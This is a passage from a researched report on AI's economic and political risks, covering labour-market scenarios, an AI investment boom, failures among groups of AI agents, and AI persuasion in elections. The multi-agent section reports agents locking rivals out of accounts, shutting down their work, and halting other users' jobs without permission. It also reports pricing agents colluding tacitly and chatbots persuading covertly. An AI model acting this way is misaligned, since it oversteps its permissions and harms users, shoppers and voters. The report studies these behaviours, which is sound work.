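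Three things prevent this in the model. Pay in cognitive jobs falls too slowly to keep everyone employed, so firms lay people off. Employers in other occupations take months to advertise all the jobs they need to fill. And laid-off cognitive workers have trouble finding jobs in those occupations, as an analyst would if she looked for work as an electrician. In normal times, about one in seven unemployed people who find a job move between cognitive and other occupations. To match this, the model makes a search in the other group 17% as effective as a search in one's own. In the extreme scenario, that figure falls to 4%.

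The results for the start of 2030 are as follows. GDP and wages are relative to the same economy without AI.

| Result in 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| GDP growth over the past year | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share (60% today) | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Wages in cognitive jobs | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wages in other jobs | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
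| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario would be hard to notice. In the substantial scenario, the labour share falls in four years by almost as much as it did in the four decades after 1980, but unemployment stays within its ordinary range. In the extreme scenario, unemployment is higher than its peak of just under 10% after the 2008 financial crisis.

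Workers as a whole earn about as much in the extreme scenario as they would without AI, because they get 45% of an economy that is a third larger. Capital owners receive all of the extra income. Cognitive workers' total pay is 31% lower, and other workers gain nearly as much as cognitive workers lose. Korinek and colleagues calculate that the government could restore cognitive workers' income with transfers worth about 9% of GDP, roughly what the United States spends on Social Security and Medicare combined.

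The unemployment figure depends heavily on how fast wages fall. In the extreme scenario, 24% of cognitive workers would be unemployed if pay in cognitive jobs hardly adjusted. If pay adjusted immediately, only 2.6% would be unemployed, but cognitive workers' wages would be 42% lower. A country could therefore suffer severe disruption with low unemployment.

Besides more capable AI, the extreme scenario assumes that AI creates no new tasks for people and that changing occupation is about four times harder than in the modest scenario. Neither assumption follows from what AI can do, and a government might be able to make changing occupation easier through training or looser licensing rules. The 17.9% figure is therefore the result of combining very fast AI progress with a labour market that adjusts poorly.

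### What the scenarios leave out

Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios and say they can't yet rule any of them out. They asked 10,980 American adults what they expected of AI, and the typical answers imply results close to the substantial scenario. According to Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?*, about one respondent in ten had views in line with the extreme scenario. The survey measures public expectations and is not a forecast.

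The model can't represent the sales lost when displaced workers spend less, so layoffs never lead to further layoffs. It also leaves out recessions, financial crashes and rapid advances in robotics. All of these could make the disruption worse than the table shows. The model also omits voters' reactions to losing their jobs and changes in government policy, which might reduce the harm or add to it.

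The model also simplifies workers. In it, an office manager who becomes an electrician immediately earns an electrician's full wage, whereas displaced workers have typically taken pay cuts of 10–20% when they found new jobs. The model also leaves out age, so it can't reproduce the gap in hiring between young and experienced workers, which is the clearest change in the American data so far.

Anthropic reports that the economists who reviewed the work disagreed with it in opposite directions. Some doubted that exposed occupations would shrink at all, and some considered the extreme scenario a thought experiment. Others thought the modest scenario already understates what the data show. More than one believed the model underestimates how much AI could speed up technological progress. Research adds little to growth by 2030 in any scenario, because the model assumes that physical work, such as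 running experiments, still slows scientists down.

### The investment boom and the fall in shares

AI could cause an economic crisis by disappointing investors as well as by replacing workers. Companies build data centres partly because they fear falling behind rivals that are building them. If AI earns less than they expected, they will all have built too much at the same time. They would cancel orders, their lenders would lose money, and people whose shares had fallen would spend less. Unlike mass displacement of workers, which is most likely if AI spreads quickly, a crash of this kind is more likely if it spreads slowly.

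The cost of a crash to the wider economy depends on how much the boom adds to output. The three scenarios can't be used to estimate that contribution because, as Anthropic acknowledges, the model leaves out demand from data-centre construction.

Suppose data centre construction and extra spending by people whose shares have risen account for a combined 0.6% of GDP, or $180 billion in a $30 trillion economy. If all of it disappeared within a year, growth of 2% would fall to about 1.4%, which would be an unpleasant slowdown but not a recession. A crash could do more damage if it bankrupted lenders or frightened companies outside the AI industry into cutting investment. How likely that is depends on who has lent to AI companies and how much.

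Technology shares fell sharply in late 2026. The Nasdaq Composite, an American share index with many technology companies, fell 5.5% on 5 November, to about 12% below its October record, The Next Web reported. An index of chip makers lost a quarter of its value over October and November, according to 24/7 Wall St. The Nasdaq fell again on 4 December, to slightly below its level after the 5 November drop. The wider economy has not followed so far, with unemployment at 4.0% in November, but shareholders and companies can take months to cut their spending.

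Reuters reported that investors were worried about how companies would finance AI, whether it would pay off, and whether the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would slow the construction of data centres. The last worry complicates the case for slowing AI to avoid economic disruption, because sudden government restrictions on AI development could themselves cause a crash. A slower boom would have left investors with less to lose, so slowing development is safer before companies have borrowed and built than afterwards.

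The annual return on capital also differs between scenarios, rising from 6.5% to only 6.6% by 2030 in the modest one and to 8.3% in the extreme one. Investors who had bought shares at prices that assumed something like the extreme scenario would lose heavily if the modest one came true. The modest scenario, which is the easiest on workers, could therefore be the most likely of the three to bring a crash.

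### What would tell the scenarios apart

All three scenarios start from the same estimate, that AI did about 1.4% of the economy's human work in mid-2026, and almost all of the difference between them comes after 2027. The model's equations imply roughly these paths.

| Share of human work done with AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-2026 | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| Start of 2028 | 2% | 4% | 7% |
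| Start of 2029 | 3% | 7% | 17% |
| Start of 2030 | 4% | 12% | 30% |

The modest and substantial scenarios would be hard to tell apart during 2027, but the extreme one should be obvious by the end of 2028. Asking firms only whether they use AI won't be enough to tell which scenario is happening. Governments would learn more by asking workers which tasks they do with AI and how much time it saves them.

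In the substantial scenario, unemployment among cognitive workers rises by 1.6 percentage points by 2030, which Anthropic's method could detect. In the modest scenario, it hardly rises at all. Wages may give an earlier sign. If AI is reducing demand for office work, office pay should fall behind pay in jobs AI can't do. In the substantial scenario, that gap is about six percentage points by 2030. Care workers and cleaners would be a better comparison group than electricians, because data-centre construction also raises demand for electricians.

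Data on where unemployed office workers find new jobs would also help. In the 2010s, about 19% of those who found a job took one outside the cognitive occupations. If many more have to do so, and their searches take longer than the usual three months or so, the labour market is moving towards the extreme scenario, even if total unemployment still looks normal.

The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard* tracks the payroll data by age and exposure to AI. If the gap reaches workers in their thirties, or if employers begin dismissing people in exposed jobs as well as not hiring them, displacement is spreading. If the gap closes while AI use keeps growing, AI was probably not the main cause. Interest rates may provide another test. After the November jobs report, economists still expected the Federal Reserve to raise them, according to Global News. Higher rates should hurt young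 people's job prospects in construction at least as much as in offices, so a further decline only in exposed office jobs would point to AI.

A new round of the Danish survey would be especially useful. If it showed that workplaces that had adopted AI agents were now hiring fewer young people than similar workplaces that hadn't, that would be much stronger evidence that AI is responsible than anything in the American data.

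## Whether rival AI systems check each other or cause instability

AI agents acting for rival parties could also cause harm through their interactions. One view is that rival AI systems restrain one another, much as rival firms and political parties do. The other is that even if each agent serves its owner well, together they can produce a result that no owner wanted.

### The case for many rival systems

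The idea that rivals can check each other is older than AI. James Madison argued in *Federalist No. 51* (1788) that the best way to stop any branch of government from taking too much power is to give the other branches the means and the motive to resist. Similarly, a company whose shopping assistant steers customers towards its own products risks losing them to a rival's assistant. Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, discussed a balance of power among many AIs in *My Techno-Optimism* (2023). He found the idea interesting but doubted that the balance would be stable, because keeping Ethereum decentralised had taken constant effort.

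Having many AI systems can also help with defence. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers gave 45 agents a shared forum and asked them to find security flaws in 15 open-source software projects. Agents based on Claude Mythos Preview found 266 flaws. Defenders can use such a team to repair software before anyone attacks it, but attackers can use one too. SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, warns that connections between agents could make it harder to predict how a cyberattack will spread.

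It is less clear that agents will police each other. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reports no evidence so far that any of the OpenAI agents in the July 2026 break-in tried to report or stop the others. Those agents all belonged to one company, so the case is weak evidence about rival systems, but it suggests that having more agents doesn't automatically mean more oversight. Agents are at least getting better at noticing lies. When one of an agent's four sources lied about which route was fastest, Anthropic's newest model still chose well about 85% of the time, while some older models' accuracy fell to 62%.

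### Three kinds of failure

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) divides failures among groups of AI agents into miscoordination, conflict and collusion. Miscoordination happens when agents share a goal but still get in each other's way. The researchers trained one model on American driving rules, under which drivers pull over to the right for an ambulance, and another on Indian rules, which they described as requiring drivers to pull over to the left. Together the two models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulations, compared with 2 of 40 for models without this training.

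Conflict happens when agents with different goals fail to reach an outcome that would have been better for all of them. The race between firms to automate is an example, as are rival persuasion campaigns that cancel each other out. Collusion happens when agents cooperate where the public wants them to compete, as in a market.

Hammond and colleagues also list seven conditions that make these failures more likely. Agents may hold private information, struggle to make believable promises, or react to one another in feedback loops. Errors can spread through a network of agents, and competition can favour ruthless ones. A group may have abilities or goals that none of its members has, and the connections between agents give attackers more ways in. They expect miscoordination to become less common as AI improves, but conflict and collusion could get worse because a more capable agent is better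 at pursuing its owner's interest.

### Pricing programs that keep prices high

Competition law mostly targets agreements. Prosecutors can charge two shop owners who meet and fix a price, but pricing programs can reach a similar price without agreeing on anything. Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues (2020) showed this in *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* with Q-learning, a simple method of learning by trial and error.

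In their main experiment, two programs sold competing products and chose among 15 prices in each period. Each program kept a table of scores, one for every price it could charge after every pair of prices the two had charged the period before. At first it chose prices at random, and over time it increasingly chose the price with the highest score. After each period it updated one score:

new score = (1 − α) × old score + α × (profit + δ × best score available next period)

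Here α is the weight on new experience, and δ is the weight on the next period's profit relative to today's. Because the formula counts future profit, a program can learn to avoid cutting its price.

Suppose two sellers each offer a product that costs 1 to supply, and there are 100 potential customers. The competitive price is about 1.47, at which each seller earns 22.3 a period. A monopolist who owned both products would charge about 1.92, at which each seller earns 33.8. If one seller cuts its price from 1.92 to 1.66 and the other doesn't react, the first earns 41.2, a gain of 7.4. But if the other then charges 1.47 for one period, the first earns at most 22.3 in that period, at least 11.5 less than if it had kept its price at 1.92. Retaliation therefore makes the cut unprofitable, and a program that repeatedly faces it learns to keep its price high.

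The programs ended up with 70% to 90% of the extra profit that a monopolist would have earned. They retaliated against price cuts for a while, then gradually raised prices again. When Calvano and colleagues lowered the discount factor δ to 0.35, which gave future profits much less weight, the share fell to 16%. This suggests that prices stayed high because of the threat of retaliation, rather than because the programs failed to learn. But the programs typically needed about 850,000 periods to settle, which is more than a year and a half if they changed prices every minute.

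Language models don't need such a long training period. Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer (2024), in *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models*, put two GPT-4 agents in nearly the same market for 300 periods. They told each agent to maximise long-run profit, didn't mention collusion, and gave the agents no way to communicate except through prices. Prices rose well above the competitive level, and were higher when the instructions only repeated that profit mattered than when they included a reminder that a lower price sells more.

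To find out why, the researchers went back to earlier points in the runs and replaced an agent's written plans with a sentence about avoiding a price war. The agent then set higher prices. When they repeated the main experiment with GPT-5.2 in February 2026, the average price was 1.79, about 22% above the competitive level. A shopkeeper who used such an agent could overcharge customers without intending to.

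How often this would happen outside the laboratory depends on how similar the sellers are. In *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion*, Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) varied one feature of the sellers at a time, using agents based on the open model DeepSeek-R1.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
|---|---|
| Two patient agents | 22% |
| One patient, one short-sighted | 10% |
| One with more market data than the other | 7% |
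| One language model, one Q-learning program | 2% to 8% |
| One larger model, one smaller | 21% |
| Three patient agents | 36% |
| Four patient agents | 11% |
| Five patient agents | 3% |

These results support the view that rivals check each other, provided there are enough of them and they differ in the right ways. A difference in ability didn't keep prices down, because the larger model set a high price and the smaller one followed. Anthropic's experiments gave less reason to think that having more rivals helps. Between three and eight agents sold the same product, and when they had a private channel, they agreed on minimum prices by the third round. One wrote that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". Without a direct channel, they still matched prices to the penny by reading a public list.

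The way a firm sets up its agent also affects prices. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied a harsher market in which the cheapest seller gets every customer. Of the 28 pairings of standard learning programs they tested, 25 settled near the competitive price. Language-model agents that saw both sellers' past prices and chose a new price every period kept prices high. Agents that saw summaries of their own profits and planned many periods at a time moved towards the competitive price. A regulator who read only an agent's instructions would miss this difference.

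Evidence from real markets is scarcer. Keppo and colleagues cite a study of German petrol stations by Assad and colleagues, who found that pricing software raised profit margins only where all local competitors had adopted it. Having their own AI agents may not protect shoppers. *Institutional AI* (2026) describes work by Affonso in which online platforms and sellers separately learn to exploit the same biases in customers' shopping agents.

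### The flash crash of 6 May 2010

Rival trading programs can also make prices collapse. On the afternoon of 6 May 2010, American share indices fell by 5–6% within minutes and recovered almost as fast. Two regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission, published a joint report on the crash that September.

Markets were already down that day because of worries about Greek debt. At 2:32 p.m. a fund manager started a program to sell 75,000 S&P 500 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The program was set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. High-frequency trading firms, whose programs buy and sell within seconds, bought many of the contracts. But these firms avoid holding large positions, so they soon began selling too.

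With few other buyers around, the firms' programs mostly traded with each other. In one 14-second period, they traded more than 27,000 contracts but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The fund manager's program responded to the higher volume by selling faster. For example, a program set to sell 9% of the previous minute's volume would sell 900 contracts after a minute in which 10,000 were traded. If trading firms then passed contracts back and forth until the volume reached 30,000, the program would sell 2,700, even though no new investor wanted to buy.

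Many other firms' systems automatically stopped trading because prices were moving strangely. Some shares briefly changed hands for a cent and others for $100,000. At 2:45 p.m. an automatic safeguard at the futures exchange paused trading in the contract for five seconds, and the price then began to recover. The exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades made at absurd prices.

Investigators disagree about how much each party contributed to the crash. Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in London, later pleaded guilty to placing large orders that he intended to cancel, which made the market look weaker than it was. Kirilenko and colleagues (2017), in *The Flash Crash*, concluded that high-frequency traders didn't start the crash but made it worse. Most of the trading programs seem to have worked as designed, though none of their owners wanted a crash.

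The United States already had a rule that stopped the whole stock market if the Dow Jones index fell 10%, but the index had fallen about 9%. In June 2010 the SEC approved a five-minute pause for any S&P 500 share whose price moved 10% within five minutes. A stricter system replaced this from 2013. Exchanges now reject trades too far from a share's recent average price, usually 5% for large companies, and pause trading in the share if its price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. The whole market stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7% in a day, stops again at 13%, and closes until the next day at 20%.

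The 7% rule stopped trading four times in March 2020, and the market reopened each time. The pauses for single shares have a more mixed record. On 24 August 2015 they took effect nearly 1,300 times, which made it hard to price funds that held the paused shares, and regulators had to adjust the rules again.

### Agents that overuse what they share

Agents that each serve one user can exhaust a resource they all need. Suppose five agents fish a lake that can hold 100 tonnes of fish, and the fish left at the end of each month double, up to that limit. If each agent catches 10 tonnes a month, the fish recover fully each month. An agent that catches 14 gains 4 tonnes, while the other four bear most of the later loss. But if all five catch 14, only 30 tonnes remain. These grow to 60, which is less than the 70 tonnes the agents try to catch in the second month, so they empty the lake.

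Hammond and colleagues describe an experiment of this kind, in which Piatti and colleagues tested 15 language models on scenarios involving a fishery, a shared pasture and industrial pollution. Even with the best models, the resource survived in only 54% of runs. Those models date from 2024 or earlier, but newer agents have made similar mistakes. When Anthropic asked agents to get jobs through a system with limited capacity, they wrote programs that requested a place 30 times a second. In one run they made 2.4 million requests, and the system accepted 117 jobs.

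Agents can also leave a resource idle. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine agents each chose between two services, one with room for six jobs and the other with room for two. With one model, all nine agents chose the larger service in all 24 trials after seeing a job succeed there, so three jobs failed each time while the smaller service went unused. The agents were copies with identical information, so they all drew the same sensible conclusion.

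### One agent each, or one for everyone

*Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) tests the second view most directly. It compared teams in which each user had a separate agent with a single agent that served everybody. The tests used 77 scenarios in four simulated settings and up to five recent models, usually with 20 runs of each arrangement. In every setting the users' wishes competed, but a reasonable compromise was possible.

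The table gives results for three settings, with Claude Opus 5 first and Claude Sonnet 5 second. The first two rows show the share of the best achievable value that the agents delivered. The third row shows how often they booked an urgent patient in time and found a new slot for the patient they had moved.

| Setting | Separate agents that could talk | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing an overnight AI budget | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
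| Programmers sharing test machines before a release | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
| Patients sharing a full clinic calendar | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, personal assistants arranged a group meal or trip, and one user made a special request, such as eating early because of medication. The single agent met the request about twice as often as the teams did.

The agents failed in several ways besides greed. In the research setting, teams spent much of the budget on jobs they never finished, and many agents did nothing at all. As teams grew from four agents to sixteen, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% to 10%. Without a way to talk, teams achieved only 7% and 2% of the best value. GPT and Qwen agents also stopped or shrank other users' jobs without permission, four to seven times a run on average. Runs with such interference usually scored higher,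 but that would not help a researcher whose job was stopped.

In the clinic, communication was often not the main problem. When patients' details arrived over several calls, for 80% of the urgent patients the team failed to book properly, at least one Opus 5 agent eventually had all the facts. The personal assistants had a problem with timing. Someone almost always sent the special request to the agent placing the order, but that agent saw it before ordering in only 47% to 67% of runs.

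Simple rules fixed much of this. Paliskara and colleagues gave the clinic agents three instructions, including not to send urgent patients elsewhere and to book before ending the call. The teams' success rose to 95.3% and 91.8%, better than the single agent without those instructions. Blocking an order until the agent had read its messages made 73% of failed Opus 5 runs succeed, compared with 46% when the researchers simply reran them. No single rule worked in every task. Appointing a lead agent helped a great deal with the research budget but hardly at all with group orders.

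The comparison also favors the single agent. It had access to everyone's requests, and its score in the research setting was the total value delivered, so it could do well by disappointing the least important users. Rival companies would rarely give one agent that much information.

Anthropic gave three agents incompatible instructions to rewrite the same program, each in a different language, and didn't tell them about each other. The agents soon assumed that someone was obstructing them on purpose. They locked each other out of accounts and wrote programs that repeatedly shut down their rivals' work. The newest model, Mythos 5, reached a truce in 98% of runs, while most runs with two older models ended by force or never settled. But the more capable models sometimes locked the other agents out before negotiating.

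### From simulations and finance to a whole economy

Finance is unusually prone to chain reactions because programs trade in fractions of a second and all react to the same prices. If two AI agents negotiate one flat's rent badly, that doesn't immediately change every other rent in the city. But an exchange can pause trading and cancel trades, and few other markets have anyone who can do that.

Bank deposits may be the most worrying case, because a failed bank doesn't recover within an hour, as a share price can. Hammond and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could cause a bank run by switching customers between financial products too readily. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank withdrew $42 billion in one day, mostly by moving the money themselves.

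The simulations leave out much of what restrains people. As Anthropic notes, agents have no reputation to lose and no court to appeal to. Real markets also have loyal customers, competition authorities and new firms that can undercut an expensive seller. Most of the experiments used copies of one model. This exaggerates how similar real agents will be, though perhaps not by much if a few developers supply most of the market. In one Anthropic test, 18 of 30 agents independently gave their work the same name. Shops that use the same model may therefore compete less than shops run by people.

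The evidence is fairly strong that pricing agents can raise prices in online markets with few sellers, and that fast financial markets need automatic halts. The evidence for harm to the whole economy is weaker, and none of these experiments suggests that agents' mistakes would together cause a recession. Persistently higher prices would hurt households, but regulators could address them without slowing AI in general.

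### One dominant system

If rivalry causes these failures, a single system that served everyone would avoid some of them. It would have no reason to flood its own queue or compete with itself for a server. But if it set every shop's prices to maximise their combined profit, prices would be even higher, because it would charge the full monopoly price that rival programs only approach. A flaw in it would also affect all its users at once.

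A single system acting for everyone would also give its owner enormous power. Someone has to decide whose appointment moves and whose job waits, and a user who disagreed with the system would have no other agent to turn to. Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025), in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, expect a milder version of this, with more surveillance and customers who find it harder to leave, if the companies that already dominate search, communication and commerce control people's agents. They want people to have agents that answer only to their users, which would require public access to capable models that no platform owns, and open standards so that different companies' agents can work together.

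Agents of this kind would still need rules for whatever they share. The clinic results suggest that, with good rules, people's separate agents can coordinate as well as a single system. Stock exchanges similarly limit price swings without owning the firms that trade on them. But clinics and exchanges have someone with the authority to set the rules, and nobody has that authority over two rival armies. In most consumer markets, a competition agency can act only after prices have risen.

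## Evidence on elections, public opinion and public institutions

AI could destabilise politics by changing what voters believe, by taking their jobs and making them angry, or by giving public institutions more work than they can handle. Large experiments show that AI is very persuasive in conversation, but nobody has measured a large effect on a real election. Evidence that job losses change votes comes mainly from studies of industrial robots and Chinese imports. The evidence that AI overloads institutions is limited to scattered cases.

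### How persuasive AI is in conversation

In December 2025, *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* found insufficient evidence of an overall difference in persuasiveness between language models and people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) then tested AI against people who argue competitively or professionally.

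Participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, exchanged text messages about it for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The strongest human persuaders were 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition. They chose the topics, spent about eight hours on paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. They moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more. AI also beat professional canvassers by 5.9 points. In a separate test, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers raised 6.6 pence more per person than the control conversation did, and AI raised 21.3 pence more.

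AI's advantage over the debaters seems to come from how much it writes. Its replies averaged 294 words and took under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words in about a minute and a half. When limited to human length and speed, AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and only tied with debaters who had practised against it. False claims persuaded about as well as true ones, and participants could hardly tell when their partner was making things up. AI would probably lose much of this advantage in a doorstep conversation, because speech is much slower than its written replies.

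In a follow-up five to ten months later, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Opinions about well-known candidates can be harder to move than opinions about policies. In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (Lin et al., 2025), Americans talked with an AI before the 2024 presidential election. An AI arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. Similar experiments in Canada and Poland found shifts of about 10 points.

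### Why covert persuasion did so little

People in these experiments had agreed to discuss politics with a stranger. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested persuasion by a chatbot that people were using for their own purposes. The researchers built a chatbot, let American voters get used to it for four weeks, and then divided 3,160 of them into three groups. For the next eight weeks, one group's chatbot quietly argued against each user's view of universal basic income whenever the conversation allowed. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot, and one of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end.

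| | Eight weeks of covert argument | One open conversation |
|---|---|---|
| People who met the topic | 60% | All |
| Typical words about basic income, per conversation | 54 | 212 |
| Shift in attitudes, in standard deviations | 0.034 | 0.36 |
| Shift in support for $1,500 a month | 1 point | 21 points |
| Rise in the impression that the chatbot was trying to persuade, in standard deviations | 0.13 | 1.55 |

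A standard deviation measures how widely people's answers vary. The one-point shift is too small to distinguish from zero, although the result for the more precise measure in the row above was barely statistically significant.

The tenfold gap has two parts, because

average effect = share of people who received the argument × effect on those who received it

Being in the covert group raised the share of people who heard the chatbot argue its assigned side by 51 percentage points. The effect on those people was therefore about 0.07 standard deviations (0.034 ÷ 0.51), a fifth of the effect of the open conversation. Limited reach explains a factor of two in the gap between the covert and open results, and the weaker effect of a passing remark explains the remaining factor of five. The remark may seem weaker partly because its effect fades, since the estimate was 0.14 for people whose last opening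 came within a day of the final survey, but Velez and colleagues had not planned that comparison in advance.

Both sets of results can be true, because Hackenburg and colleagues measured what AI can do once someone argues with it, and people rarely do that unprompted. In the last week of September 2026, five weeks before the midterm elections, only about 0.5% of American conversations with Claude concerned elections or voting, and users asked for a voting recommendation in about 0.01%.

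A campaign could still seek out conversations openly. If it persuaded one voter in fifty to have a conversation just before a referendum on basic income, and those voters all responded as the participants did, support would rise by 2% of 21 points, or about 0.4 points, which would decide only a very close vote.

The experiment doesn't rule out stronger covert methods. A company could train a model to be more persuasive, or slant its answers on many subjects for years. But outsiders can test a chatbot by asking it the same questions every week, and even the restrained remarks in the experiment made users more likely to find the chatbot biased and less willing to keep using it.

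### Whether rival campaigns cancel out

If two campaigns use equally persuasive AI and reach equally many voters, their efforts might cancel out. Suppose both can move 21% of the people they talk to, but one reaches 3% of voters and the other 2%. The first gains 0.63 percentage points and the second 0.42, so the campaign with the wider reach has a net gain of 0.21 points. AI would then amplify advantages that campaigns already have, such as money and lists of supporters' phone numbers.

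Two sides with the same AI tools may not be equally persuasive. In the covert experiment, arguments for basic income moved opponents by 0.057 standard deviations, while arguments against it moved supporters by 0.022, partly because it was easier for the chatbot to mention the policy favourably in passing. In open conversations the imbalance reversed, with arguments for basic income moving opponents by 0.22 and arguments against it moving supporters by 0.42. Lin and colleagues' AI was also more persuasive when arguing for Harris than for Trump.

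Hackenburg and colleagues point out that even equal access would give power to the companies that supply the AI, because they decide which positions their models will argue for. Competition between suppliers is only a partial remedy. A campaign can switch to another model if its first choice refuses to help, but voters cannot choose which model they talk to. The researchers also say that cheap persuasion could help a small charity compete with a rich lobby, and that voters might be better informed if what the AI told them were accurate.

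### Coordinated AI personas

Both experiments involve one chatbot talking to one person. In *How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (2025; published in *Science* in 2026), Schroeder, Cha and colleagues worry more about thousands of AI personas posing as independent citizens. Each persona would keep a consistent identity and memory, adapt to how people respond, and coordinate with the others while varying what it writes. Older networks of fake accounts were often detected because they posted the same text at the same time.

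A network of personas run by one operator could sway opinion without winning any arguments, because people judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it. Suppose 100 people post in a town's online forum and 30 of them want to close a shelter for migrants. If an operator adds 60 personas who agree, 90 of the 160 posters, a majority, appear to want it closed. Large groups often judge well because their members make different mistakes, and adding 60 personas that all repeat one operator's mistake can remove some of that advantage.

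Schroeder and colleagues also explain that well-meaning groups couldn't simply cancel these swarms out with their own, because social media rewards outrage more than civility and honest campaigners won't impersonate people. The paper presents the harms as conditional, and the main precedent is reassuring. When Russia's Internet Research Agency ran fake Twitter accounts during the 2016 American election, 1% of users saw 70% of the content, and researchers detected no effect on opinions or turnout. But that operation relied on human staff, and AI would remove much of the cost.

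*Automated Disinformation and Malicious AI Swarms* (2026) concludes that the components of AI swarms are emerging but that nobody has shown fully autonomous swarms to be in wide use. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) describes the closest recent case, which people still directed. Iranian operatives used ChatGPT to invent seven reporters and write almost 100 false stories for small and medium-sized news outlets, some of which published them. OpenAI detected the operation and stopped it.

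Suspicion of manipulation can be enough to disrupt an election. In December 2024, Romania's Constitutional Court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies described a coordinated TikTok campaign for Călin Georgescu, who had unexpectedly finished first. The country had to vote again, although nobody has established how many votes the campaign changed.

### AI content in real elections

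Researchers have counted AI content in elections much more often than they have measured its effect on votes. In *Deepfakes in the 2025 Canadian Election*, Livernoche, Musulan and colleagues (2025) classified 5.9% of the election images they collected from three social networks as deepfakes, meaning images made or altered by AI. Most of the deepfakes were harmless or non-political, and the harmful ones drew 0.1% of all views on X. Kapoor and Narayanan reviewed cases from 2024 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *We looked at 78 election deepfakes*. They argue that the hard part of spreading a lie is getting people to see it, and that AI doesn't make that easier.

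American campaigns have nevertheless taken up AI quickly. By October 2026, the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections (Xinhua, *How AI muddies the waters ahead of U.S. midterm elections*, 2026). Earlier that month, *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads* (Franz and Ridout, 2026) reported that many such advertisements didn't disclose their use of AI.

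Disclosure laws don't seem to have reduced campaigns' use of AI much. Gueorguieva, Tran and Weber (2026), in *Measuring Generative AI Content in Political Campaigns*, examined websites, emails and X posts from the campaigns of 12,977 American candidates between 2023 and 2025. Detectable AI content increased throughout, and challengers used it more than incumbents. Twenty-six states had passed laws on deceptive AI content, but overall their candidates did not use measurably less AI than candidates elsewhere. The laws cover only deceptive content, though, so campaigns in those states can still use AI to draft routine emails.

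James Talarico, the Democratic Senate candidate in Texas, won in November despite being the target of the most prominent deepfake of 2026. Reuters reported in *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) that the Republican Party's Senate campaign committee released a video in March in which a computer-altered Talarico appeared to call radicalised white men the country's greatest terrorist threat. His win doesn't show that the video had no effect, because he might have won by more without it. Javaid (2026), in *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere*, writes that Republican strategists think campaigns are still learning to use AI.

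Gueorguieva and colleagues cite research suggesting that deepfakes are likelier to erode confidence in elections and the media than to change how voters see a candidate. Walker (2026) reports in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election* that experts worry voters will start to doubt real recordings too. Chatbots are little help in detecting fakes. In tests by the Brennan Center, a legal research institute, most could not recognise AI-made images, even their own, although the chatbots consistently rejected conspiracy theories about elections.

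*What We Now Know About AI and Elections* (Bode and Groome, 2026) reports that 8% of American adults said they had used a chatbot for information about the 2026 election. Kevin Greene of Princeton University audited chatbots' answers about who could vote and when, where and how to do it. Accuracy was mostly between 92% and 95%, but lower in Spanish. If everyone in that 8% had asked one such question, about one in 200 American adults would have received a wrong answer.

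### Votes after robots and imports

People who lose out economically may vote for radical change. Frey, Berger and Chen (2018) found in *Political machinery* that support for Trump in 2016 was significantly higher in parts of the United States where industry had adopted more robots. They calculated that Michigan, Pennsylvania and Wisconsin would have voted for Hillary Clinton, making her president, if exposure to robots had not increased in the years just before the election.

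Even a small effect could have done this. Trump won each of the three states by less than 0.8 percentage points, so Clinton would have carried them if fewer than four voters in a thousand had switched to her. In a research note on the election, David Autor and three other economists calculated that she would also have won all three if competition from Chinese imports had grown half as fast. Both calculations can be right, because almost any factor that moved half a percentage point of the vote from one candidate to the other could have changed the result.

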